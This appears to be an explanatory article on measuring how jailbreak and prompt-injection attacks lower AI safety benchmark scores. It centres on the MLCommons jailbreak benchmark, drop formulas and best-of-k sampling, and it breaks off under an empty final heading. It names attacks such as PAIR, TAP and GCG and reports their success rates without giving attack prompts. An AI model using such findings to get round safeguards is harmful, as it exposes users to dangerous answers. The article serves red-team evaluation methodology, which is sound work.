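# Measuring how far adversarial attacks lower AI safety scores: drops from a baseline and their statistical significance

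## What is compared when an attack lowers a safety score?

Companies that build language models try to make them refuse, or answer harmlessly, when a user asks for help with something dangerous. Testers check this by sending a fixed list of hazardous prompts to the system, meaning the model, its settings and any filters around it. The safety score is the percentage of answers that count as safe.

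In a jailbreak, a user rewords a request, wraps it in a story or changes its format to get it past the safeguards. Testers imitate this by turning an unaltered hazardous prompt, the seed prompt, into one or more attack versions that ask for the same thing in disguise. Each method of disguising the prompt is an attack type. The safety score on the seed prompts is the clean baseline, and the score on their attack versions is the attacked score. The absolute drop is the clean baseline minus the attacked score, in percentage points.

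*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a rule that takes a prompt and its answer and returns a verdict on whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for set phrases, or a second language model with written instructions. Large tests mostly rely on a model because tens of thousands of answers are too many for people to read. A safety score is a count of a judge's verdicts, so a different judge may give the same answers a different score.

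Many studies instead report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. If each attack version gets one answer, and success means an unsafe answer, this rate is 100% minus the safety score under attack, so a score of 60% means a 40% attack success rate. Neither figure measures how the system behaves when nobody is attacking it.

Testers need the baseline to tell how much of a low score is due to the attack. Suppose two systems both score 60% under attack, but one scored 99% on the plain prompts and the other scored 62%. The attack lowered the first system's score by 39 points. It lowered the second's by only 2, since that system was already giving unsafe answers to 38% of plain requests. The first system has a problem with disguised requests, while the second has a problem with requests of any kind, which work on jailbreak defences would mostly not fix.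 The drop alone can also mislead, because the system with the smaller drop is no safer under attack and is less safe on plain prompts.

### The MLCommons protocol

A public example of this kind of test comes from MLCommons, a non-profit industry association. Its AILuminate benchmark grades chat systems on their answers to hazardous prompts. In October 2025, MLCommons added a test of systems under attack, which *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes as version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark.

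1. The testers send the system 1,200 seed prompts without any change. The prompts come from AILuminate's public practice set and cover twelve hazard categories, among them violent crimes, privacy, hate and specialized advice. Some imitate a naive user and others a user who knows the subject.
2. A judge, here a single language model with written instructions, reads each answer together with its seed prompt and labels it "violating" or "non-violating". The share of non-violating answers is the clean baseline.
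3. An attack generator turns every seed prompt into several attack versions, one for each attack type. Version 0.5 uses only attacks that fit into one message, and it applies every attack type to every seed prompt, so that no type or prompt counts for more than another.
4. The system answers each attack version. The same judge labels the answers, again with the original seed prompt in view, which helps it to see what the disguised request was about.
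5. The testers take the share of non-violating answers over all attack versions, which is the attacked score, and subtract it from the clean baseline.

Goel and colleagues subtract the safety score under attack from the baseline score and call the difference the Resilience Gap. MLCommons treats this gap as the benchmark's ultimate score but reports the other two scores beside it. In MLCommons' example, a model that is safe 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points.

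The real average was very close to that illustration. Across 39 text systems, Goel and colleagues found an average score of 79.89% at baseline and 60.07% under attack. They report the drop as 19.81%, meaning percentage points (subtracting the two scores gives 19.82, presumably because of rounding). All 39 systems scored lower under attack. In a smaller trial of five systems that accept images as well as text, the averages were 83.25% at baseline and 57.98% under attack.

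Goel and colleagues write that a tester needs a standard set of prompts that models refuse in order to tell whether a jailbreak has worked. On average, though, the judge labelled about a fifth of the answers to the plain prompts as violating. When a plain prompt already gets an unsafe answer, an unsafe answer to its attack version is weak evidence that the attack had any effect.

MLCommons also converts scores into five grades, from Poor to Excellent, which hide some of the drop. The grades compare a system's share of unsafe answers with that of a reference system. On MLCommons' public results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 systems received a lower grade under attack. The "Good" grade on that page covers 7.7% to 23.1% unsafe answers, so a system's safety score could fall by 15 percentage points without changing its grade.

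Goel and colleagues tested only models whose weights anyone can download. They drew them from the top 100 such models on a public leaderboard in late August 2025, skipped any that failed to run, and withheld the names of those they tested. The average therefore describes 39 systems that were available and easy to test at that time, and does not necessarily apply to commercial systems or later models. The team presented version 0.5 as a draft, meant to find out whether the method gives a usable signal.

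*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) superseded version 0.5 in October 2026, so the figures of 79.89% and 60.07% belong to an earlier draft. MLCommons had at first planned version 1.0 for early 2026. The first step towards it was a methods paper published that February. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by how they work and keeps the sequence of baseline, attack and comparison. MLCommons (2026) announced it with the words "This is not a Benchmark release". Maple and colleagues held back comparative results because they had not yet checked how reliable the judge was for each family of attacks, and they thought rankings might mislead readers until that was done.

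### Four outcomes for one prompt

Each seed prompt has one verdict before the attack and one after it, so there are four possible outcomes. Some prompts may change from unsafe to safe, so an average drop of 20 points can occur even when more than 20 in every 100 prompts change from safe to unsafe. The table below uses invented numbers for one system, 1,200 seed prompts and a single attack type.

| | Safe under attack | Unsafe under attack | Total |
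|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe on the plain prompt | 660 | 300 | 960 |
| Unsafe on the plain prompt | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Total | 720 | 480 | 1,200 |

The clean baseline is 960 safe verdicts on 1,200 prompts, or 80%. Under attack, the count falls to 720, or 60%. The verdict changed on 360 prompts, 300 from safe to unsafe and 60 from unsafe to safe, so the 20-point drop is a net loss of 240 safe verdicts.

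An attack can sometimes make an answer safer. Goel and colleagues suggest that the system may recognise the attack and refuse, or that the disguised prompt may confuse it so much that its answer contains nothing harmful. An answer can also be scored as safer by chance. Many systems choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer on one run and an unsafe one on the next, and a judge can mislabel either answer.

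The two scores alone do not determine the numbers inside the table. The score would also fall from 80% to 60% if 240 prompts flipped from safe to unsafe and none flipped the other way, or if 480 became unsafe while all 240 of the originally unsafe ones became safe. The same two scores can therefore result from as few as 240 changed verdicts or as many as 720. For this reason, Goel and colleagues include the flips in each direction, for each attack type and over all types, among the outcomes that their method can report. They interpret many flips in both directions as a sign that a system's ordinary safety and its resistance to attack are fairly independent.

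An attack success rate does not account for failures that occur without the attack. In the table, the judge found 480 unsafe answers under attack, a success rate of 40%. But 180 of them came from prompts that the system had also answered unsafely without the attack, so the attack may not have caused those failures.

### From a score to a claim about the system

A developer or regulator uses a test of 1,200 prompts to learn how the system would do on requests of that kind in general. The true rate over a stated population of prompts and attacks is the target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, and the test score is an estimate of it. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the difference with two jailbreak methods that succeed in 65% and 40% of attempts. The first method did better in those attempts, but the claim that it is the better method also covers attempts nobody observed.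 To give such a claim a definite meaning, they ask for a statement of what counts as an unsafe answer, which population the harmful prompts represent, and what conditions and resources the attacker has. For a drop, the target quantity is the true clean rate minus the true attacked rate. If a tester doesn't state the population, readers will assume one, and they can easily mistake a figure for one-message English prompts for a figure about jailbreaks in general.

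Even with a well-defined target, the measured score will differ from it by some amount, because the score depends on which prompts were drawn. This is sampling error. Suppose a system's true clean rate is 80% and a tester draws 1,200 prompts at random. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,200, or about 1.2 percentage points. With 100 prompts it is 4 points. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews earlier statistical work on language models, in which researchers warned that small evaluations make comparisons unreliable. The calculation also somewhat understates the error in real tests, because it assumes that each prompt is an independent random draw. People write test prompts in batches on similar themes, and ten variations on one idea provide less information than ten separate ideas.

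A confidence interval expresses sampling error as a range. For the invented table, a 95% interval for the drop runs from about 17 to 23 percentage points. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh prompts and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true drop. The 95% does not refer to the share of prompts or attack types that show a drop within the range. The interval also does not account for errors that recur in every repetition. If the judge is too lenient with a certain kind of answer, a larger test gives a narrower interval around the same wrong value. Chouldechova and colleagues focus mostly on such errors because they think intervals and significance tests cannot fix a comparison between badly measured quantities.

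The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if the attack made no difference. Suppose that in a very small test ten prompts change their verdict, eight from safe to unsafe and two from unsafe to safe. If the attack had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. Ten tosses split 8 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 11% of the time, so the p-value is 0.11. By the common convention, which requires a p-value below 0.05, this result is too weak to rule out chance. A split of 300 to 60, as in the table, would almost never happen by chance. Because the calculation assumes that the attack does nothing, a p-value of 0.11 does not mean there is an 11% probability that the attack does nothing, though people often misread it that way. A small p-value also doesn't mean that the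 drop is large, since with enough prompts even a half-point drop will produce one.

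## How is the drop calculated, and why do the formulas rank systems differently?

Testers can compare a system's clean baseline score with its score under attack by subtraction, by division, or with a statistical measure of the difference's size. The choice of formula can change which of two systems ranks higher.

The table below applies five formulas to the average scores from MLCommons' draft benchmark, 79.89% at baseline and 60.07% under attack. The corresponding unsafe rates are 20.11% and 39.93%.

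| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Absolute drop | 79.89 − 60.07 | 19.8 percentage points |
| Relative drop | (79.89 − 60.07) / 79.89 | 24.8% |
| Ratio of unsafe rates | 39.93 / 20.11 | 1.99 |
| Odds ratio | (39.93 / 60.07) / (20.11 / 79.89) | 2.64 |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √0.7989 − 2 arcsin √0.6007 | 0.44 |

These results come from the two average scores. Averaging 39 separate ratios, one for each system, would give somewhat different numbers.

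An absolute drop of 19.81 percentage points means that about 20 more of every 100 prompts get an unsafe answer under attack than in plain form. Goel and colleagues print the drop as "19.81%" rather than "19.81 percentage points", so a reader could take it for a percentage of the baseline and put the attacked score at 64.1%, which is four points too high.

The relative drop is the share of the baseline lost under attack. Here it is about a quarter, so for every four safe answers to the plain prompts there were about three under attack.

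The ratio of unsafe rates compares failures instead of successes. Unsafe answers were about twice as common under attack. A writer could therefore correctly report the same two scores as a 25% fall in safe answers or as a 99% rise in unsafe ones, which sounds far worse.

The odds ratio gives a result of the same size whether the tester counts safe or unsafe answers. The odds of an unsafe answer are the number of unsafe answers divided by the number of safe ones. These odds were 0.25 on the plain prompts and 0.66 under attack, so the odds ratio is 2.64. Using the odds of a safe answer instead gives 1/2.64, which is the same change in the other direction. Odds ratios are common in statistical work because logistic regression, a standard method for yes/no outcomes, produces them directly. People often misread an odds ratio of 2.64 as 2.64 times as many unsafe answers, but the true multiple here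 is 1.99. The two figures are close only when unsafe answers are rare in both runs. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% unsafe doubles the rate and has an odds ratio of 2.02.

### The Performance Drop Rate

Researchers who test language models often call the relative drop the Performance Drop Rate. The name comes from *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark originally titled PromptBench. It measures how much typos, synonyms and irrelevant sentences in an instruction lower a model's performance on ordinary tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, translating a text or solving a maths problem. To calculate the rate, divide the total score with the altered instruction by the total score with the original one, then subtract the result from 1. This equals the drop divided by the baseline.

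Zhu and colleagues divided the drop by the baseline for two reasons. Their tasks used different scoring scales, so five points lost in translation quality were not comparable with five points lost in classification accuracy. The baselines also varied widely between models and datasets. They concluded that comparing absolute drops might not be meaningful.

Only the second reason applies to safety tests, where every score is already a percentage of safe answers. Zhu and colleagues also avoided much of the difficulty with baselines by first testing nine models on the original instructions and continuing with only six, because some performed poorly. A safety benchmark normally keeps systems with poor baselines, since finding them is part of its purpose.

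*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) applied the formula to refusals. The researchers asked successive versions of several model families a set of forbidden questions, with and without jailbreak attacks, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The score was the share of questions that the model refused to answer.

In Liu and colleagues' results for two early versions of GPT-4, the version that refused more often, both with and without an attack, had the larger relative drop. The June 2023 version rejected 53.7% of the plain questions and 50.0% under an attack called PAIR, a relative drop of 7%. The November 2023 version rejected 91.2% and 55.0%, a relative drop of 40%. Liu and colleagues attribute the low drop rates of the weaker versions mainly to their low scores, and they warn against using the drop rate as the only metric.

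Subtraction puts the two versions in the same misleading order here, with absolute drops of 3.7 and 36.2 points. The June version had a small drop because it already answered nearly half of the forbidden questions when they were undisguised.

### The objection to relative drops

*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) criticised the Performance Drop Rate because a rise and a fall of the same size can produce drop rates of very different magnitude. The paper studied harmless changes of wording, such as capital letters, missing punctuation and paraphrases, which can improve or worsen a model's answers. A fall in score from 0.8 to 0.1 has a drop rate of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 has a drop rate of −700%.

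The asymmetry arises because a score cannot fall below zero. A drop rate therefore cannot exceed 100%, but a rise from a very low baseline can be many times the baseline. A few such rises can dominate an average. The results of Zhu and colleagues probably include an example. When they tested a model called Vicuna on altered instructions designed for another model, one average drop rate was −1.39, apparently an improvement of 139%. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual values spread, was 5.67. None of those values can be above 1, so a spread that wide must come from some very large negative ones.

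Ackerman and colleagues also object that the drop rate is undefined when the baseline is zero and the later score is not. This happens often in tests like theirs, which compare the verdict on one original question with the average for its variants, because the baseline is zero whenever the original answer was wrong. Researchers usually leave such cases out, which can bias the average.

A relative drop is undefined when the baseline is zero. A whole safety test rarely has a baseline of zero, but a tester who calculates a relative drop for each seed prompt will have this problem with every prompt that got an unsafe answer without the attack. Excluding those prompts changes what is measured to a rate among only the prompts that got a safe answer at baseline.

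The complaint about asymmetry is weaker for attacks than for harmless rewording, and Ackerman and colleagues accept that adversarial tests do not typically improve scores. But one of the five image-and-text systems in the smaller MLCommons trial scored higher under attack. Liu and colleagues also found that the June version of GPT-4 rejected 62.5% of requests under an attack called TAP, up from 53.7% on the plain questions, a relative drop of −16%.

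A tester could make the formula symmetrical, but Ackerman and colleagues point out that the result could then no longer be read simply as the share of performance lost. They recommend a different measure.

### Cohen's h

As an alternative, Ackerman and colleagues adapt a measure that the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed for comparing two proportions. In Cohen's version, the tester takes the square root of each score, finds the angle whose sine is that number, doubles the angle, and subtracts the result for the attacked score from the result for the baseline. For the MLCommons baseline of 79.89%, the square root is 0.894, the angle is 1.106 radians and the doubled angle is 2.212. For the attacked score of 60.07%, the doubled angle is 1.774, so the difference is 0.44. Ackerman and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a drop is negative, and divide by π to get a scale from −1 to 1.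 The MLCommons drop is −0.14 on that scale.

The calculation of h transforms the percentages first because their standard error depends on the score. With 1,200 independent prompts, it is about 1.4 percentage points for a true score of 50% but only 0.3 points for a true score of 99%, so a two-point drop is much easier to tell from chance near 99% than near 50%. The transformation stretches both ends of the scale so that the standard error is about the same almost everywhere (0.029 for 1,200 prompts). Two drops with the same h are therefore about equally easy to detect, whatever their baselines.

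Cohen's h also avoids both objections to the drop rate. A change between 0.8 and 0.1 has a size of 1.57 in either direction, and h is defined even when a score is zero.

Ackerman and colleagues use a second version that averages the absolute values across questions. On a set of factual questions, one Llama 3 model averaged −0.04 with the signs and 0.15 without them, on the scale from −1 to 1. Many questions had moved in each direction, so the changes largely cancelled out in the signed average. Flips between a clean and an attacked run can cancel out in the same way.

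Their evidence for h is limited. They tested it only on harmless rewording, with seven models and three datasets. They report a correlation of about 0.995 between h and the drop rate, but they calculated it with the original score fixed at 1, so it doesn't show that the two measures agree when systems start from different baselines, which is the difficult case. They add that other measures may suit continuous scores better, but this matters little for safe/unsafe verdicts.

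A larger problem for safety work is that the thresholds used to interpret h have nothing to do with harm. By Cohen's convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Ackerman and colleagues see such thresholds as an advantage because they help a tester reach a practical decision. But if a system's safety score falls from 99.9% to 99.0%, h is 0.14, below the threshold for a small effect, even though unsafe answers have become ten times as common. In a million hazardous requests, that is 10,000 unsafe answers instead of 1,000.

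### Three systems in three different orders

Differences between the formulas matter most when the baselines are far apart. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report scores that illustrate this in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. Before trying any defences, they tested eight fairly small models on 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public collection, and on 3,120 attack versions made by applying six attack types to each instruction. Another language model judged the responses. The table shows three of the eight models, with drops and ratios calculated from the published scores.

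| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen3-8B-Think | DeepSeek-7B-Chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean baseline | 99.8% | 97.3% | 54.8% |
| Attacked score | 86.5% | 52.0% | 21.7% |
| Absolute drop (points) | 13.3 | **45.3** | 33.1 |
| Relative drop | 13.3% | 46.6% | **60.4%** |
| Ratio of unsafe rates | **67.5** | 17.8 | 1.7 |
| Odds ratio | **77.9** | 33.3 | 4.4 |
| Cohen's h | 0.66 | **1.20** | 0.70 |

Bold type marks the largest change in each row. Qwen3-8B-Think had the largest absolute drop. DeepSeek-7B-Chat had the largest relative drop because, although it lost fewer points, it started from a much lower baseline. Llama-2-7B-Chat had the largest ratio of unsafe rates, even though it had the smallest absolute drop of all eight models and the highest score under attack. The relative drop and the ratio of unsafe rates rank these three models in opposite orders.

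The ranking reverses because the formulas divide by different quantities. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the clean safety score. Dividing 45.3 by 0.973 hardly changes it, while dividing 33.1 by 0.548 nearly doubles it. The ratio of unsafe rates is 1 plus the absolute drop divided by the clean *unsafe* rate, which is 13.3 divided by 0.2 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 33.1 divided by 45.2 for DeepSeek-7B-Chat. A low baseline therefore increases the relative drop, and a baseline close to 100% increases the ratio of unsafe rates. If all the systems had the same baseline, all five formulas would rank them in the same order.

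The figure of 67.5 also depends on a single unsafe answer, because an unsafe rate of 0.2% on 520 prompts is one answer. A second unsafe answer would have lowered the ratio to about 35, and with none the ratio would have been undefined. It is undefined for another of the eight models, Qwen-7B-Chat, which scored 100% on the plain prompts and 79.0% under attack. Its 21-point loss has no ratio of unsafe rates and no odds ratio, so a tester who ranked the models by either measure would have to leave it out or adjust the counts.

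The ratio still reflects a real difference. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to about one in 500 plain prompts and about one in seven attack prompts, so a developer who saw only the plain-prompt result would badly underestimate how often the model fails under attack. Reporting the two percentages shows this more reliably than reporting their ratio.

Cohen's h and subtraction both rank the same model as most changed, but Cohen's h puts Llama-2-7B-Chat almost level with DeepSeek-7B-Chat, whose absolute drop was two and a half times as large. This is because Cohen's h gives extra weight to changes near 100%, where Llama-2-7B-Chat started.

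Such reversals can also occur at baselines higher than DeepSeek-7B-Chat's. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the PAIR attack lowered the share of requests rejected from 100% to 36.3% for one version of GPT-3.5, and from 71.3% to 25.0% for an earlier version. The newer version lost 17 more percentage points than the older one, but its relative drop was slightly smaller, at 63.7% against 64.9%.

### Floor and ceiling effects

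A floor effect occurs when a score has little room to fall. A system that gives safe answers to 15% of plain prompts can lose at most 15 points, so its absolute drop could never reach the 19.8-point average of the MLCommons systems. It would look more resistant than most of them even though it was unsafe before the attack.

The effect begins well above zero, because prompts can also change from unsafe to safe. The absolute drop has two parts:

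absolute drop = (share of safe prompts that turn unsafe × clean safety score) − (share of unsafe prompts that turn safe × clean unsafe rate)

In the invented table of 1,200 prompts, 300 of the 960 safe prompts turned unsafe (31.25%), and 60 of the 240 unsafe prompts turned safe (25%). The baseline is 80%, and the formula gives a drop of 20 points, from 25 points lost and 5 gained. If the attack had the same two flip rates on other systems, the drop would be 28.4 points with a baseline of 95% and 3.1 points with a baseline of 50%. With a baseline of 40%, the score would rise by 2.5 points. These differences come entirely from the baseline.

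Dividing by the baseline fully corrects for this only if no unsafe prompt turns safe, because the relative drop then equals the share of safe prompts that turned unsafe. If prompts flip in both directions, the correction is incomplete. In the same example, the relative drop would be 30% for a baseline of 95%, 25% for 80% and 6% for 50%.

The MLCommons results fit this pattern. Of the twelve hazard categories for which Goel and colleagues give average scores, the four with the lowest baselines also had the four smallest drops. The average score for hate prompts fell 25.71 points from 88.90%, while the score for sexual content prompts fell only 6.41 points from 59.28%. Goel and colleagues describe sexual content as an outlier that contributed less to the overall reduction. The low baseline probably accounts for part of this, but systems may also treat that category differently, and average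 scores are not enough to separate the two explanations.

This matters when someone bases a decision on the drop. Goel and colleagues suggest that an organisation set a maximum acceptable drop for each hazard before it releases a product. Under a limit of ten points, the average result for sexual content would pass, although the judge labelled 47% of the answers under attack as unsafe, while the result for hate would fail with 37% unsafe. Such a limit can also penalise improvement. If a developer raises a system's clean baseline from 62% to 90% and its attacked score stays at 60%, the drop grows from 2 points to 30, even though the system is safer on plain prompts and no worse under attack. A release rule therefore also needs a minimum for the attacked score.

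A very strong attack can create a floor effect even among systems with good baselines. If it lowers every system's score to nearly 0%, each absolute drop roughly equals that system's clean baseline, so the system that was safest on plain prompts appears the most vulnerable. The relative drops are all close to 100%. Neither measure then shows which system resists attack better, and testers would need a weaker attack to find out.

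Five of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested scored between 97.3% and 100% on the plain prompts. This is a ceiling effect: the prompts were too easy to reveal much difference between the five models, which scored between 52.0% and 86.5% under attack. When baselines are this high, the absolute and relative drops are nearly the same, and both are close to the attack success rate. Ranking by drop then gives almost the same order as ranking by attacked score. Ratios of unsafe rates are least reliable here because they depend on a handful of failures on the plain prompts.

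### Measuring a drop against other systems

All the formulas so far use only one system's scores. Image classifier researchers have also used results from other systems to account for differing baselines. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich (2019) tested classifiers on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images. Their relative corruption error divides the extra errors a classifier makes on images with one kind of damage by the extra errors made by AlexNet, an older classifier used as the reference.

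A safety tester could do the same by dividing each system's absolute drop by that of a reference system. This doesn't change the ranking for a single attack type, because the tester divides every drop by the same number. It matters when an average covers attack types of unequal strength. Suppose one attack type lowers the reference system's score by 40 points and another lowers it by 5. A system that loses 20 and 10 points has ratios of 0.5 and 2, which show that it is unusually weak against the milder attack. In a plain average of the points, the stronger attack would largely hide this weakness. The method fails if the reference system loses nothing, and it gives unstable results if the reference system loses very little. It also doesn't remove floor effects, since the numerator still depends on the baseline.

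In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Rohan Taori and colleagues compared the accuracy of many classifiers on a standard test with their accuracy on a changed one and fitted a curve to the results. The curve predicts an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the changed test from its accuracy on the standard one. A classifier's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the changed test minus the predicted accuracy.

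In a jailbreak test, the curve would predict an attacked score from a clean baseline. If systems with a baseline of 90% typically score 70% under attack, a system that scores 78% has an effective robustness of 8 points. This method handles differing baselines more directly than division does, because the curve includes any floor effect the other systems show. But it requires results from many systems, and the answer changes when the tester adds or removes some of them. It also requires that the baseline predict the attacked score. Five of Wang and colleagues' eight models had nearly equal baselines but differed by more than 34 points under attack, so the baseline would have predicted their attacked scores poorly.

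MLCommons uses a reference system in a third way, to turn scores into grades. Shaona Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, introduced version 1.0 of the organisation's general safety benchmark, and Goel and colleagues reuse its grading for the jailbreak test. They divide a system's unsafe rate by that of the reference system:

- Excellent: an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less, whatever the reference system's rate
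- Very Good: at most half the reference rate
- Good: more than half but less than one and a half times the reference rate
- Fair: from one and a half times to just under three times the reference rate
- Poor: three times the reference rate or more

The published limits of the "Good" grade, 7.7% and 23.1%, imply a reference rate of about 15.4%. At that rate, "Poor" begins at about 46%. The average MLCommons system rose from 1.3 times the reference rate on plain prompts to 2.6 times under attack, so its grade fell from "Good" to "Fair".

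The grades tolerate some errors by the judge, since a small change in the labels usually leaves a system in the same band. But they measure drops unevenly. A system can lose a grade by going from 7.6% to 7.8% unsafe, yet keep its grade after falling 15 points within the "Good" band. Goel and colleagues report that six text systems fell by two grades. Five went from Good to Poor, which requires a loss of at least 23 points. The sixth went from Very Good to Fair, for which a little over 15 is enough. A system that starts at Poor cannot lose a grade, because Poor is the lowest.

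Grades also depend on which system is used as the reference. For the draft benchmark, Goel and colleagues chose an open-weight system that performed well and was small enough to run easily. If they had chosen one with an unsafe rate of 10%, the same average scores would have been graded Fair on plain prompts and Poor under attack.

### Choosing and reporting a measure

The best measure depends on what the reader wants to find out. For a company that expects attacks on its product, the score under attack usually matters more than any version of the drop.

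| Question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| How often does the system answer safely under attack? | Attacked score |
| How many more unsafe answers per 100 prompts are there under attack? | Absolute drop |
| What share of the safe answers is lost, after counting flips both ways? | Relative drop |
| How many times as common do unsafe answers become? | Ratio of unsafe rates |
| How do the odds change, for example in a regression? | Odds ratio |
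| How large is the change compared with chance variation? | Cohen's h |
| Does the system do better under attack than its baseline predicts? | Effective robustness |
| How does the drop compare with that of a chosen system? | Drop divided by the reference system's drop |
| How does the unsafe rate compare with that of a chosen system? | AILuminate grade |

Testers should report both raw scores alongside whichever figure they put first. A relative drop of 25% could be a fall from 80% to 60% or from 40% to 30%, and an absolute drop of 20 points could be a fall from 99% to 79% or from 21% to 1%. The fall from 99% to 79% makes unsafe answers 21 times as common. The fall from 21% to 1% makes them only 1.25 times as common, but it removes almost all the safe answers. With both raw scores, a reader can calculate the absolute drop, the relative drop, both ratios and Cohen's h.

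Testers should also give the numbers of prompts and unsafe answers in each run, along with a confidence interval for the drop. The counts are especially important for ratios. A reader who sees "one unsafe answer in 520" instead of "0.2%" can tell that a 67-fold increase depends on a single verdict.

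## When can a clean score and an attacked score be compared?

The drop from a clean baseline to an attacked score measures the effect of an attack only if only the attack changed between the two runs. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Both also apply to drops, because the clean baseline is 100% minus the success rate of an "attack" that leaves the prompt unchanged.

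The paper's first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two target quantities must be comparable. Its example of a failure is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Part of the difference comes from the extra year, and enrolling more patients wouldn't remove that part. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each score must accurately measure its own target quantity. A test can meet the first condition and still fail the second, for instance if the judge misreads answers or if some of the "hazardous" prompts are harmless.

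### How extra attempts create a drop

In jailbreak tests, the clean and attacked scores often come from different numbers of attempts. In one-attempt scoring, the tester scores a single answer to each prompt. In best-of-k scoring, the tester collects k answers for each seed prompt and counts the attack as successful if the judge labels any of them unsafe. Researchers call both results an attack success rate.

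Suppose a prompt gets an unsafe answer with probability p on each attempt. If k attempts are independent, the chance that all k answers are safe is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.01 and k = 392, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

| Chance of an unsafe answer per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
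| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

An attack that has no effect can still appear to lower a safety score. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of answering unsafely on each attempt, with or without the attack, and a prompt counts as safe only if every attempt gets a safe answer. If the tester makes one attempt on each plain prompt and 392 on each attacked prompt, the clean baseline is 99% and the attacked score is 2%. The 97-point drop comes entirely from the extra attempts.

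In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues presented an attack that sends the plain prompt under many different sampling settings. They compared it with GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of characters to the prompt. They collected eight answers under each of 49 settings for their attack, or 392 per prompt, and a scoring model picked the one most likely to count as a success. GCG got one answer per prompt. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues, who reanalysed the comparison, suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the prompt versions it produces during its search.

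They then repeated the experiment with 49 answers per prompt under every setting. With one-attempt scoring, the success rate on the 13B model stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures, where the model's choice of words is most random. With best-of-49 scoring, the rate rose as the settings became more random.

The two results are compatible because temperature affects prompts differently. At low temperatures, most prompts succeed either nearly always or nearly never, so further attempts add little. At higher temperatures, some prompts become less likely to succeed, while others go from almost no chance to a small one. The average success rate hardly changes, but many of the prompts with a small chance succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

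For the same reason, putting an average success rate into the formula can give the wrong answer. If every prompt has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 392 attempts per prompt succeed at least once on 98% of prompts. If one prompt in ten has a 10% chance and the others have none, the average is still 1%, but 392 attempts succeed on only 10% of prompts. When attempts are independent, the formula gives the highest success rate possible for a given average.

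Real results can fall well short of that maximum. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation by assuming that the attack's chance of success on each prompt follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the share of prompts still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α is smaller if many prompts have almost no chance of being broken. From 100 attempts per prompt,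 they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one that did better with one attempt did worse with 15. A comparison that gives both attacks the same number of attempts therefore holds only for that number, and a tester who wants a general ranking needs results for several numbers of attempts.

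Readers can make the same mistake by comparing success rates measured over different numbers of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives prompt injection success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% within 15 attempts, which is ten times the Opus 5 rate for the same number of attempts but 100 times its one-attempt rate.

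*The Great Pretender* (2026) does the opposite and counts an attack as successful only if all k attempts succeed, because it studies how reliably an attack works. With k = 5, a prompt that has an 80% chance of success per attempt then counts as a success only 33% of the time. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) defends counting any unsafe answer, arguing that a single answer can hide a rare but serious failure. The choice depends on what the score is meant to estimate. One-attempt scoring estimates how often a single request gets an unsafe answer, while best-of-k scoring estimates how often someone who keeps trying will get one.

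### A baseline with equal attempts

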